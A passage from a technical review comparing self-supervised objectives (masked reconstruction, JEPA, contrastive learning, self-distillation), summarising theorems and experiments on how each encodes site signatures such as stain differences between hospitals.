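MAE and JEPA both learn features with a high $\lambda$ early, but only JEPA also prioritizes those with a high $\rho$. When Littwin and colleagues generated data in which the features with the largest $\lambda$ had the smallest $\rho$, MAE learned them in order of $\lambda$ and JEPA in the reverse order. In an encoder with $L$ layers, a feature's final weight is $\rho^{L}$ under JEPA and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ under MAE. With five layers, features with $\rho$ of 0.9 and 0.5 have final weights of 0.59 and 0.03 under JEPA, a ratio of about 19. Under MAE, the weights are 0.92 and 0.56, a ratio of 1.6.

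This helps if the unwanted variation is random noise, which differs between $x$ and $y$ and so has a low $\rho$. A stain is the same in both halves of a slide, so its $\rho$ is close to 1 and it would be among the features that JEPA learns most readily. Littwin and colleagues suggest that the bias towards predictable features may explain why JEPA is vulnerable to spurious or slowly changing ones. The proofs also require a special initialisation and data whose features do not mix, and Littwin and colleagues expect real data to depart significantly from the second condition.

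The disadvantage of pixel targets may also come partly from factors other than the target itself. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, compared autoencoders with JEPA on a simulated linear system with adjustable noise. JEPA initially seemed markedly more robust, but much of the autoencoders' disadvantage came from asymmetries between the two objectives and from the small number of components the autoencoders could keep. An autoencoder with gates that learned to select predictable components matched or beat JEPA at every noise level.

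### How much augmentation each objective needs

Augmentation can train a network to ignore certain kinds of variation. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives how closely the augmentations must resemble the unwanted variation for a network to discard it under each objective.

In this model, every sample is the sum of a signal and a nuisance. The signal occupies $k$ directions, with variance $s_i$ in direction $i$. The nuisance occupies the remaining directions, with variance $\lambda_i^{\Gamma}$. It is drawn independently for each sample, and every view of a sample contains the same nuisance. Augmentation adds fresh noise to each view. Part of this noise is generic, with variance $\lambda_i^{\Theta}$ in direction $i$, and the rest imitates the nuisance, with variance $\alpha^2\lambda_i^{\Gamma}$. The imitation is absent at $\alpha = 0$ and has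 the same variance as the nuisance at $\alpha = 1$. For slides, $\alpha$ would be the strength of a random recolouring that resembles real differences in stain.

The encoder outputs exactly $k$ numbers, so it can keep the whole signal only if it drops the whole nuisance. Van Assel and colleagues solve this problem exactly for both objectives. Each solution amounts to scoring the directions and keeping the top $k$. For a direction with variance $v$ in the data, to which augmentation adds variance $a$, the scores are

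$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}}, \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

The joint embedding score is the share of the variance that stays the same between views, and it cannot exceed 1. The reconstruction score has no upper limit and grows with $v$. An encoder recovers the signal when the lowest signal score is above the highest nuisance score. With unlimited data, reconstruction achieves this if and only if

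$$\alpha^2 > \alpha^2_{\mathrm{RC}} = \max_{i>k}\left(\frac{\lambda_i^{\Gamma}}{\eta^2} - \frac{\lambda_i^{\Theta}}{\lambda_i^{\Gamma}} - 1\right), \qquad \eta = \min_{i\le k}\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{s_i+\lambda_i^{\Theta}}}$$

and joint embedding if and only if

$$\alpha^2 > \alpha^2_{\mathrm{JE}} = \max_{i>k}\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{\lambda_i^{\Theta}}{\lambda_i^{\Gamma}}\right), \qquad \delta = \min_{i\le k}\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda_i^{\Theta}}$$

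Here $\eta$ and $\delta$ are the lowest signal scores under the two objectives, and a negative threshold means that no imitation is needed. The reconstruction threshold rises roughly in proportion to the nuisance variance. The joint embedding threshold never exceeds $(1-\delta)/\delta$, however strong the nuisance becomes.

Suppose there is one signal direction with variance 4 and one nuisance direction, and the generic augmentation adds variance 1 to the signal and 0.1 to the nuisance. The signal then scores $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.79$ under reconstruction and $4/5 = 0.8$ under joint embedding.

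| Nuisance variance | Objective | Signal score | Nuisance score without imitation | Imitation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Reconstruction | 1.79 | 3.99 | α² above 3.99 |
| 16 | Joint embedding | 0.80 | 0.99 | α² above 0.24 |
| 1 | Reconstruction | 1.79 | 0.95 | None |
| 1 | Joint embedding | 0.80 | 0.91 | α² above 0.15 |

When the nuisance is strong, reconstruction needs an imitation with twice the nuisance's standard deviation, while joint embedding needs about half. When the nuisance is weak, reconstruction succeeds without imitation because the signal varies more than the nuisance. Joint embedding still fails without imitation because the generic augmentation disturbs the signal proportionally more than it disturbs the nuisance.

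Van Assel and colleagues prove more generally that joint embedding has the lower threshold if every nuisance variance is above $\eta^2/\delta$, and reconstruction does if every one is below it. With a single signal direction, $\eta^2/\delta$ equals the signal variance, so in the example the objective with the lower threshold changes at a nuisance variance of 4. They recommend reconstruction when the nuisance is weak and nobody knows which augmentations would help, and joint embedding when the nuisance is strong or good augmentations are available.

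In this model, joint embedding gains its advantage only when augmentation disturbs the nuisance proportionally more than the signal. If augmentation adds the same amount of noise in every direction, both scores rise with $v$, and both objectives keep the directions with the most variance. This agrees with a proof by Balestriero and LeCun that uniform Gaussian noise does not make an autoencoder's features more useful.

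More data can make up for a badly chosen augmentation in supervised learning, but not in self-supervised learning. When labels are available, the nuisance varies among samples with the same label, so its covariance with the label shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, and so does the weight the classifier gives it. A large enough dataset therefore makes the nuisance harmless whatever the augmentation. Without labels, extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how much the nuisance varies. In the example with variance 16, a reconstruction encoder with $\alpha^2 = 1$ would keep the nuisance whether it trained on a thousand slides or a billion.

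Van Assel and colleagues trained SimCLR and a supervised network with the same augmentations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, corrupted by effects such as fog and frost. As the corruption became more severe, SimCLR's accuracy fell in some cases from about 80 to 40 per cent, while the supervised network's stayed fairly stable. Adding a milder version of the same corruption to the augmentations helped SimCLR in 67.5 per cent of the 80 combinations of corruption type and severity. In the heaviest fog, it raised the accuracy of VICReg, a joint embedding method that prevents collapse by keeping its outputs varied and uncorrelated, from 43.5 to 70.9 per cent. These experiments support the argument about augmentation but not the comparison between objectives, because they did not include a reconstruction method.

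### From random noise to a site signature

Van Assel and colleagues give batch effects in single-cell data as an example of irrelevant variation, so their theorem would cover differences between laboratories. But even their single-cell experiment used synthetic Gaussian noise as the nuisance, and a real site signature violates several of the theorem's assumptions.

All slides from one hospital share a stain, whereas in the theorem the nuisance is drawn separately for each sample. Sharing a stain matters little by itself, because the scores depend only on how much the stain varies across the pooled slides. It becomes a problem when stain is correlated with tissue. In the opening example the correlation between stain and tumour is 0.6, and it would stay at 0.6 even if each hospital sent a thousand times as many slides. The proof for supervised learning requires this correlation to approach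 zero, so the guarantee that more data will help no longer applies. Even if patients do not differ systematically between hospitals, chance correlations shrink as the number of hospitals grows, rather than the number of slides.

Correlation weakens the self-supervised thresholds as well. If signal and nuisance have a correlation of 0.6 in the example with nuisance variance 16, joint embedding with $\alpha^2 = 1$ still responds to the nuisance, although it is well above its threshold of 0.24 and should drop the nuisance completely according to the theorem. When the same optimisation problem is solved with the correlation included, a change of one standard deviation in the nuisance moves the representation about 17 per cent as far as the same change in the signal. For reconstruction at $\alpha^2 = 5$, which is also above its threshold, the figure is about 19 per cent. Stronger imitation reduces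 the remaining weight but does not bring it to zero.

The theorem also assumes that signal and nuisance lie in separate directions. A darker stain changes the same pixels that show the nuclei, so an augmentation that imitates it will also alter some of the biological signal. Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such overlap. Their example is simulated spatter, where strong noise may destroy useful features and adding more during augmentation is less effective.

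The limit of $k$ outputs is another difference. Real encoders output hundreds of numbers or more, so they can represent both signal and nuisance, as Grisi and colleagues found for tumour status and hospital. For such encoders, the scores indicate at best which kind of information will be more prominent.

These conditions made a large difference in an experiment with a moving dot. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) compared reconstruction with JEPA versions of SimCLR and VICReg on image sequences in which a dot moved over a noisy background. The networks were trained without augmentations, then tested on whether a linear probe could recover the dot's position from their representations. When the background changed in every frame, all the methods worked. When it stayed fixed within a sequence but differed between sequences, both JEPA methods failed, while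 reconstruction still worked unless the background was much brighter than the dot.

The fixed background identifies its sequence much as a stain identifies a hospital. An encoder that copies the background and ignores the dot satisfies both joint embedding losses. Its output is identical for frames that should match and differs between sequences, which prevents collapse. A reconstruction network must also reproduce the dot. Here a strong nuisance favoured reconstruction, contrary to the general advice of Van Assel and colleagues, probably because no augmentation disturbed the background and the reconstruction network had enough capacity to represent both. This is a toy task, but its background resembles a site signature more closely than independent noise does, because the two inputs being compared always share it.

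Finally, the theorem treats contrastive learning and self-distillation as one class. It replaces negatives, slow teachers and every other protection against collapse with a single constraint that keeps the outputs uncorrelated and equally varied. This removes a difference between the two methods that could matter when data come from different sites. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found that two contrastive architectures learned slow nuisance patterns in simulated and experimental data. The remedy was to take the negatives from the same trajectory as the positive pair. All the candidates then share the slow pattern, so it no longer helps the network pick the right one. The equivalent for slides would be to take all negatives from the same hospital as the positive pair. Self-distillation has no negatives, so it cannot use this remedy.

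### The corruption test on photographs

Van Assel and colleagues also compared the objectives directly, using deep networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They corrupted the images with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur at several severities, and pretrained MAE, DINO and BYOL on the corrupted images for 500 epochs. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear probes. The table gives accuracy in per cent at severities 1 and 5.

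| Corruption | MAE | DINO | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.9 → 46.8 | 68.7 → 60.2 | 66.7 → 58.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.6 → 44.8 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 67.2 → 56.4 |
| Zoom blur | 64.1 → 51.3 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 70.1 → 63.8 |
| Mean relative drop | 25.1 | 10.5 | 12.4 |

The last row gives each drop as a percentage of the accuracy at severity 1. MAE lost about twice as much as the other two and also had the lowest accuracy at every severity, so it ranks last in both relative and absolute terms. The direction of this result agrees with the theorem's prediction for a strong nuisance.

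However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. BYOL used a convolutional network, ResNet-50, while MAE and DINO used the same vision transformer. Comparing MAE with DINO removes the difference in architecture, but each method kept its default augmentations, and DINO's, unlike MAE's, include random changes of colour and sharpness. In the theorem's terms, DINO's augmentations may have imitated some of the corruptions better, most obviously blur. A linear probe on a frozen encoder also puts MAE at a disadvantage, and 500 epochs may be too few if MAE learns its useful features late in training.

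None of the three methods uses explicit negatives. The table's caption lists SimCLR, but the corresponding row and the text both list BYOL. The result is therefore evidence about self-distillation, and extending it to contrastive learning requires a further assumption.

The corruptions are also a poor substitute for differences between hospitals. Each training set had one type of corruption at one severity, applied to all classes alike, so unlike the stain in the opening example, the corruption could not reveal a site associated with the label. A closer imitation would pool images with two different corruptions, make one of them more common in some classes, and test the model on images with a third. The experiment measures how well each method learns from degraded images, which is relevant to a hospital with a poor scanner but does not test transfer to another hospital.

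### The shape of the mask

In masked objectives, the arrangement of the hidden patches can matter more than the prediction target. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100 to predict either pixels or, as in I-JEPA, the output of a moving-average teacher. They used eight kinds of mask, which had the same numbers of hidden and visible patches and differed only in how the hidden patches were arranged. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs.

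| Hidden region | Pixel target | Latent target |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal strips | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| Evenly dispersed patches | 53.1 | 42.0 |
| Random patches | 55.1 | 40.8 |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| Four blocks | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Two blocks | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Quadrants | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| One block | 58.3 | 62.9 |

Changing the shape of the mask changed accuracy by 25 points for latent targets and by 7 for pixel targets. Pixel targets gave accuracy 10 to 14 points higher with strips, scattered patches and small blocks, but latent targets gave accuracy 2 to 6 points higher with larger regions. An experimenter who used random masks would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one who used four blocks.

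Xie and Alanwar attribute this to how easily a network can estimate a missing patch from its visible neighbours by smooth interpolation. Strips are as contiguous as blocks and cover the same area, but they are only one patch tall, so every hidden patch is next to a visible one. The loss only requires the encoder to supply enough information to predict the target, so if interpolation is enough, the encoder need not represent objects. Unlike a pixel target, which is fixed, the teacher's outputs then become low-level too, because the teacher follows the encoder, and this makes the task even easier.

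To test the explanation, they replaced the moving teacher with a frozen network that already produced meaningful features. The gap between random and block masks fell from 19 points to 1.5, strong evidence that the moving target causes most of the sensitivity. The moving target may also explain why Lowe and colleagues could use a teacher's deeper layers as targets only after switching to large blocks.

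Masks can also fail by hiding too much. Quadrants did worse than two or four blocks, and Xie and Alanwar attribute this to hidden patches that lie too far from any visible one, so prediction becomes guessing. The position of the blocks also mattered. They drew 16 placements of four blocks for each image and trained on either the hardest or the easiest to fill in. Training on the hardest gave accuracy 6.5 points higher than training on the easiest, on average over five pairs of runs.

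With the best mask for each target, the latent target scores 65.3 per cent and the input target 59.8 per cent. These results come from a small encoder, tested with a linear probe on photographs from the same source as the training data. Xie and Alanwar did not measure how either target affects a site signature, but their explanation suggests that changing the mask would not remove one. The visible patches of a slide have the same stain as the hidden ones, so the hidden stain remains predictable however large the hidden region is.

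## Theory: why a shared latent space mixes site with content

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a joint embedding encoder keeps everything that two views of a sample share and discards everything that augmentation changes. A site signature such as a slide's stain therefore counts as content, just as a tumour does, if the augmentations don't change it. The theorem covers non-linear encoders and allows the shared and changing factors to be correlated, whereas the theorem by Van Assel and colleagues does neither.

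### What two views share

In this model, hidden factors $z$ generate each sample through an invertible function, $x = f(z)$. The factors fall into two groups, $z = (c, s)$. Content $c$ is the same in both views, while style $s$ can change, so the second view is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. The encoder $g$ minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is small when the two views have similar representations. The second term prevents collapse because $H$, the entropy of the representations, is highest when they fill the available space evenly. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this form as the number of negatives grows.

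According to the theorem, the output of any encoder that minimises this loss is an invertible function of $c$, so it contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof first shows that an encoder can minimise both terms using content alone, since content is identical in the two views and varied enough to fill the space. Every other minimiser must then also give both views exactly the same output. An encoder that responds to a style factor cannot do this, because augmentation sometimes changes that factor.

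If crops are the only augmentation, stain, scanner sharpness and tumour type are all content. Random recolouring turns stain into style, but sharpness remains content. Only a pair of images from two different hospitals would turn the whole site signature into style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with the SimCLR loss on rendered images of seven kinds of object. The background hue in these images plays a similar role to a stain. In the table, the hue column gives R², the share of the variation in hue that a regression on the representation explains. The class column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier.

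| Augmentation | Background hue (R²) | Object class (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Colour distortion | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The hue results agree with the theorem, but the class results do not. An object's class is the same in both crops, so the encoder should have kept it along with the hue. Yet class accuracy with small crops was 0.14, about what guessing among seven classes would give. The encoder kept both hue (0.97) and class (1.00) when von Kügelgen and colleagues re-rendered the scene with the object and spotlight in new positions instead of cropping the image. They suspect that real augmentations introduce extra variation and that the encoder then takes shortcuts. An encoder can therefore keep a shared tint in place of the content of interest, as well as alongside it.

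### Where slides break the assumptions

The proof needs several conditions that tissue slides are unlikely to meet.

| Assumption | How slides can break it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both views have the same content | One crop misses the tumour, or recolouring hides the nuclei | The encoder discards some biology as style |
| Each style factor can vary freely around its value | Recolouring changes several properties in lockstep | A combination that stays constant survives as content |
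| Factors are continuous and every combination can occur | Hospital is a category, and one hospital may send only tumours | The proof does not apply |
| The encoder outputs one number per content factor | Real encoders output hundreds of numbers | Spare outputs can encode style |
| Data are unlimited and training reaches the best solution | Batches are finite and training stops early | Easy features may crowd out difficult ones |

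In simulations, Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with more outputs than content factors used the excess to encode style, because this raised the entropy. A large encoder may therefore still encode stain even if recolouring changes the stain in every view.

The last assumption affects how strong the recolouring has to be. At the exact optimum, the encoder must ignore stain if it changes at all between views, so even very mild random recolouring would be enough. But with a finite batch, mild recolouring leaves dark and light slides easy to tell apart, and separating them can lower the loss more than the small mismatches between views raise it. This is consistent with the SimCLR experiments on photographs, in which stronger colour distortion gave better features.

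The theorem still holds when style is correlated with content, but the correlation makes a site probe harder to interpret. In another simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues made style depend on content. The encoder still recovered the content almost perfectly, but the R² for style rose from 0.06 to 0.80 because much of the style could now be predicted from the content. A hospital can likewise be predicted from its mix of tumours.

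### The reward for encoding site

Training never reaches the exact optimum, so which features the network learns also depends on how much each one lowers the loss and how easy it is to learn.

In masked reconstruction, the encoder can lower the loss by representing differences in tone between hospitals. Suppose that two hospitals contribute equally and that their average pixel values are 0.4 and 0.6. A decoder with no information would predict 0.5 everywhere, and the difference between hospitals would add 0.1² = 0.01 to its mean squared error. A decoder that received the hospital's identity could avoid this part of the error. The encoder can get the tone from the visible patches and pass it to the decoder. Training still favors representing tissue structure as well, because the rest of the error depends on it.

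In contrastive learning, an encoder can use site to rule out negatives. Suppose there are 128 candidates, 64 from each of two hospitals. An encoder that outputs the same vector for everything has a loss of log 128, or 4.85. One that encodes site perfectly and nothing else can rule out the 64 candidates from the other hospital, which lowers the loss to log 64, or 4.16. This is only 14 per cent of the possible reduction, which leaves much to gain from other features. With 32 hospitals of equal size, however, only four candidates come from the right site, so the same encoder lowers the loss to log 4, or 1.39, which is 71 per cent of the possible reduction. Pooling more hospitals therefore increases how much encoding site lowers the loss, even though it weakens chance correlations between site and diagnosis.

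These figures were derived for idealised encoders. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) reports the closest experimental test, which added channels of random bits to each image. Augmentation did not alter the bits, so they were the same in both views. Since $n$ random bits divide the images into $2^n$ groups, five bits correspond to 32 hospitals of equal size whose patients do not differ. On handwritten digits, a few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features, and the effect persisted with larger datasets, different batch sizes and other contrastive losses. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, was barely affected. BYOL also suffered in preliminary tests, so the problem does not require negatives.

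Chen, Luo and Li argue that the model fails to learn image features because the contrastive loss saturates. Once the added bits separate most of the candidates, learning from the image reduces the loss very little, and each further bit requires a batch about twice as large to compensate. The effect should be weaker on slides, because a stain is harder to detect than clean binary channels and colour augmentation disturbs it.

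The competing feature can also be part of the image. In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on one canvas and enlarged one from 20 to 80 pixels. At the standard temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7 to 20.3 per cent, close to the 16.5 per cent that an untrained network achieved. A supervised network stayed at 99 per cent. With the larger digit at 80 pixels, lowering the temperature to 0.05 gave SimCLR an accuracy of 39.9 per cent.

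Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, asked whether better optimisation would solve the problem. They proved that, for any given feature, some encoders reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while ignoring it and others reach the same loss while distinguishing all its values. In the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the best encoder keeps all the content. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about capacity. Robinson and colleagues assume that each feature is varied enough to fill the whole output space by itself, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the output has exactly enough room for all the content, so the encoder needs all of it to fill the space. A hospital label with a few values cannot fill a large space, so an encoder has to learn something else as well, but the loss does not determine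 what.

Their experiments used images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures. Across 33 SimCLR encoders, those with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Lowering the temperature, which concentrates the loss on the most similar candidates, improved performance on shape and texture but worsened it on colour. A low pretraining loss on pooled slides is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents tissue well.

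Robinson and colleagues also proved that if the positive pair and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. This supports taking all negatives from the same hospital. But the proof assumes that features are independent, and it counts a feature as suppressed only if the representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. In the opening example, 80 per cent of hospital A's slides and 20 per cent of hospital B's contain tumours, so an encoder that placed tumours in one region of the latent space would give the two hospitals different distributions. It could not make them equal without losing information about tumours.

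### The preference for equal clusters

Self-distillation has no line-up of candidates, but it needs some way to prevent collapse, and many methods do this by spreading samples over clusters. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that several such methods favour clusters of equal size. Their proof covers VICReg, the clustering method SwAV and Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), a self-distillation method. It extends to SimCLR under further assumptions. The MSN loss is

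$$L_{\text{MSN}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^{+}, p_n) - \lambda H(\bar{p})$$

Here $p_n$ and $p_n^{+}$ are the cluster probabilities for two views of sample $n$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over the batch. The first term is a cross-entropy that rewards confident agreement between views, and the second term rewards equal use of the clusters.

Suppose an encoder has only two clusters and could sort slides consistently either by hospital or by diagnosis. The first term is zero in both cases, so the choice depends on $H(\bar{p})$. If the hospitals contribute equally, sorting by site gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. If a tenth of the slides contain a tumour, sorting by diagnosis gives 0.33. The loss therefore favours sorting by site. In the opening example, half of all slides contain a tumour, so the two options tie. If one hospital supplied almost all the slides, sorting by site would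 be worse. Real models have thousands of clusters and can combine site with tissue, so the preference would be weaker.

Assran and colleagues illustrated the preference for equal-sized clusters with small grey photographs that had a handwritten digit in one corner. Some digits were much more common than others, and an MSN model with this preference discarded the digit. When they changed the preferred cluster sizes to match the digits' frequencies, each image's nearest neighbours shared its digit. A preference for equal-sized clusters could also make an encoder drop a rare tissue type, but they did not test this on medical data or with site labels.

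They also pretrained models on batches that each contained images from very few ImageNet classes, eight for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. MAE lost only 0.1 points, and data2vec, which trains a student to predict a teacher's representations of masked inputs, lost 0.8. Data2vec has a teacher like MSN's but no term that balances clusters, so how a method prevents collapse seems to matter more than which family of objective it uses. In visualisations, MSN's clusters had shifted from object classes towards shape, pose and texture. Batches dominated by normal tissue might similarly lead an encoder to divide slides by stain.

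This analysis did not include DINO, although DINO's centring also discourages any category from staying dominant. DINOv2 is more closely linked to the analysis because it adopts SwAV's procedure for equalising clusters. In pathology, *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) compared two small vision transformers trained on the same slides, one with DINOv2 and the other with cancer-type labels. A probe identified the institution more accurately from the DINOv2 model. This suggests that self-distillation keeps more of the site signature than supervised training does, but the comparison did not include masked reconstruction or contrastive learning.

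### Scans and reports in one latent space

Some models train one encoder on images and another on text so that matching pairs get similar representations. CLIP, the best known, applies a contrastive loss to photographs and their captions. A medical version might match scans with radiology reports. This doesn't strictly need augmentation, because the scan and the report are already two views of the patient.

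Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the content theorem to such pairs. Each data type now has its own generating function and its own private factors:

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2)$$

Here $m_1$ might be noise in the scan and $m_2$ the wording of the report. Under conditions like those of the earlier theorem, contrastive learning recovers the shared content $c$ and discards both private factors. This could remove a site signature that appears only in the scans.

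The proof requires $m_1$ and $m_2$ to be independent, which can fail when the hospital influences both. Suppose hospital A has a scanner that sharpens edges and radiologists who write in full sentences, while hospital B has softer images and reports in note form. Image sharpness then predicts writing style. An encoder pair that represents the hospital can rule out reports from the other hospital, just as SimCLR can rule out slides with the wrong stain. The hospital's influence becomes shared content, even though sharpness and sentence structure are otherwise unrelated. Rewriting all reports in one style before training should weaken the incentive to represent the hospital, although differences in patient mix would still link the scans to the reports.

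Daunhawer and colleagues tested their theorem on rendered scenes with short descriptions. The encoders recovered the object's shape and position, which were in both the images and the descriptions, and mostly discarded its rotation and the background colour, which were only in the images. But a classifier could still identify which of five types of phrase a description used, with an accuracy of 48 to 80 per cent. They attribute this to phrasing being a discrete factor, whereas the theorem requires continuous ones. The hospital that data come from is also a discrete factor, so the theorem does not cover it either. They also conclude that, without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, including one that is shared because of a confounder.

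Large image-text models depart further from the theorem. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 encoders captured which camera took a photograph and how it was processed, for example by compression or sharpening. Image-text models generally encoded these properties most strongly, although the theorem would predict that they discard them, since captions rarely mention them. For a CLIP model, 70.0 per cent of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 58.3 per cent for MoCo v3 and 54.1 per cent for DINOv2.

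Ramos and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of strong augmentation in image-text training. When they trained an image-text model with and without augmentation, the augmented version encoded less of this information. That experiment is better evidence than the comparison of released encoders, which also differ in training data and architecture. None of the 47 encoders was a masked autoencoder, so the study can't be used to rank all three objectives. Its results suggest that pairing scans with reports does not remove the need for augmentations that alter the traces a scanner leaves in an image.

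### Physiology and practice

Content and style depend on the choice of augmentations and need not match what a doctor would consider relevant. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, divide the hidden factors by their role in the outcome instead. A patient's record $x$ depends on physiology $z$ and practice context $c$, which includes a hospital's workflow, measurement policy and documentation. The outcome $y$ depends on physiology alone:

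$$x \sim p(x \mid z, c), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid z)$$

The letter $c$ now stands for practice rather than content. In this model, an ideal representation $h(x)$ would keep $z$ and drop $c$. Zhang and Li argue that reconstruction keeps both, because both help to determine the record. They support this with a decomposition of the mutual information between the representation and the record:

$$I(h;X) = I(h;Z) + I(h;C \mid Z)$$

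The decomposition omits a term. The representation is computed from the record alone, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(h;X) = I(h;Z) + I(h;C \mid Z) + I(h;X \mid Z,C)$$

The last term is information about the part of the record that neither physiology nor practice determines, such as random measurement error. Suppose physiology, practice and measurement error are independent coin flips, one bit each, and the representation copies all three. The left side is 3 bits, but Zhang and Li's right side is 2. Their version holds if physiology and practice completely determine the record, or if the representation has discarded the remaining noise. Omitting the term does not undermine their main point that training for reconstruction favors representations that retain information about practice.

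Turning the model into a training objective creates a more serious problem. The objective trains a classifier to predict the hospital from $h$, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail. This penalises $I(h;C)$, all the information $h$ contains about the hospital, but the decomposition identifies only $I(h;C \mid Z)$, the part that physiology does not explain, as unwanted. The two are equal when the representation keeps only physiology and patients do not differ between hospitals. In the opening example, patients do differ, so a representation of tumour status alone would contain 0.28 bits of information about the hospital. The objective would penalise this representation even though it does not encode the stain.

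Zhang and Li write that their objective encourages $h$ to be independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome. That would be a better aim than independence across all patients, because an $h$ that encodes only tumour status satisfies it. But their classifier receives $h$ without the outcome, so its failure to predict the hospital is evidence of independence across all patients. Giving the classifier the outcome, or balancing outcomes across hospitals, would bring the method closer to the stated aim. Their model transferred better to a held-out hospital than its baselines did, so the objective may still be useful where its derivation does not hold.

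The model also assumes that practice does not affect the outcome. This is plausible for a tumour that is already present when a laboratory stains the tissue. It is less plausible for Zhang and Li's own tasks, which include predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. Zhang and Li list intervention policies among the differences between hospitals, and treatments can prevent deaths. Readmission may also depend on how early a hospital discharges its patients.

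If practice does affect the outcome, the second equation becomes $y \sim p(y \mid z, c)$, and discarding information about practice can lose up to $I(Y;C \mid Z)$ of information about the outcome. Suppose equally ill patients have a 10 per cent risk of death at one hospital and a 20 per cent risk at another. A model given only physiology, and trained on equal numbers from both, would predict 15 per cent at both, which is wrong for each. Keeping the practice context would correct the predictions for these two hospitals, but predicting the risk at a third would require outcomes from that hospital or knowledge of how its treatment differs.

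### Encoding, entanglement and reliance

A representation encodes site if a probe can recover site from it. It entangles site with content if the features that carry content also change with site. A classifier relies on site if its prediction changes with site while the tissue stays the same. In the three representations below, which differ in these respects, $t$ is the strength of the tumour signal and $s$ is the darkness of the stain.

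| Representation | Is stain entangled with tumour? | Can a linear classifier isolate the tumour signal? |
|---|---|---|
| $(t,\; s)$ | No | Yes, by ignoring the second number |
| $(t + 0.5s,\; s)$ | Yes | Yes, by subtracting half the second number from the first |
| $t + 0.5s$ | Yes | No |

All three representations encode stain, at least partly. With the first, a classifier relies on stain only if stain correlates with the training labels, as in the opening example. With the third, any classifier that uses the tumour signal also relies on stain, even if the training labels are perfectly balanced across stains.

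The second representation is safe only if the classifier learns from the training data to make the subtraction. It cannot learn this if all the training slides come from one hospital and have the same stain. It could then use the first number alone and work well on that hospital's slides, but a darker stain from another laboratory would look like a stronger tumour signal. Entanglement can therefore cause errors at a new site even when site and label are uncorrelated in the training data.

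The content theorem guarantees only that the encoder recovers content up to an invertible function, and such a function can mix tumour and stain in complicated ways. The loss does not favour a representation with a separate axis for each, because any rearrangement that still maps the two views to the same output and keeps the outputs evenly spread scores equally well. A linear classifier may be unable to undo a non-linear mixture even though no information is missing. This is the main theoretical reason to expect entanglement whenever site counts as content.

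Ramos and colleagues used compressed photographs to test when an encoder's representation of compression harms classification. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours and varied only the compression of the images. Accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline when the training images had random compression levels, or all had one level that differed from the test image's. Accuracy fell sharply for many image-text models when training images of the wrong classes shared the test image's compression level and those of the right class did not. The self-supervised models were the least affected. Each encoder was the same in every condition, so the harm depended on how compression was associated with class as well as on how strongly the encoder represented compression.

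They found a similar effect with 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and an older camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the rest of the collection came from the partner's type of camera, but success fell below 85 per cent in at least one case when it came from the query's type. This kind of retrieval has no trained classifier that could learn to ignore the camera, so the result depends directly on how prominent the camera's signature is in the latent space.

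## Controlled comparisons across laboratories: cell images and single-cell data

In theory, the better objective depends on the strength of the nuisance variation, the augmentations and the mask, so only experiments can settle which one transfers better. Some of the best-controlled experiments are in cell biology. Its public datasets are large enough to pretrain models from scratch with several objectives on the same data, and laboratories record which batch and plate each sample came from. Unlike hospitals, which cannot exchange their patients, several laboratories can also treat the same type of cell with the same compounds, so site need not be associated with the biology.

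### Four encoders trained on seven laboratories

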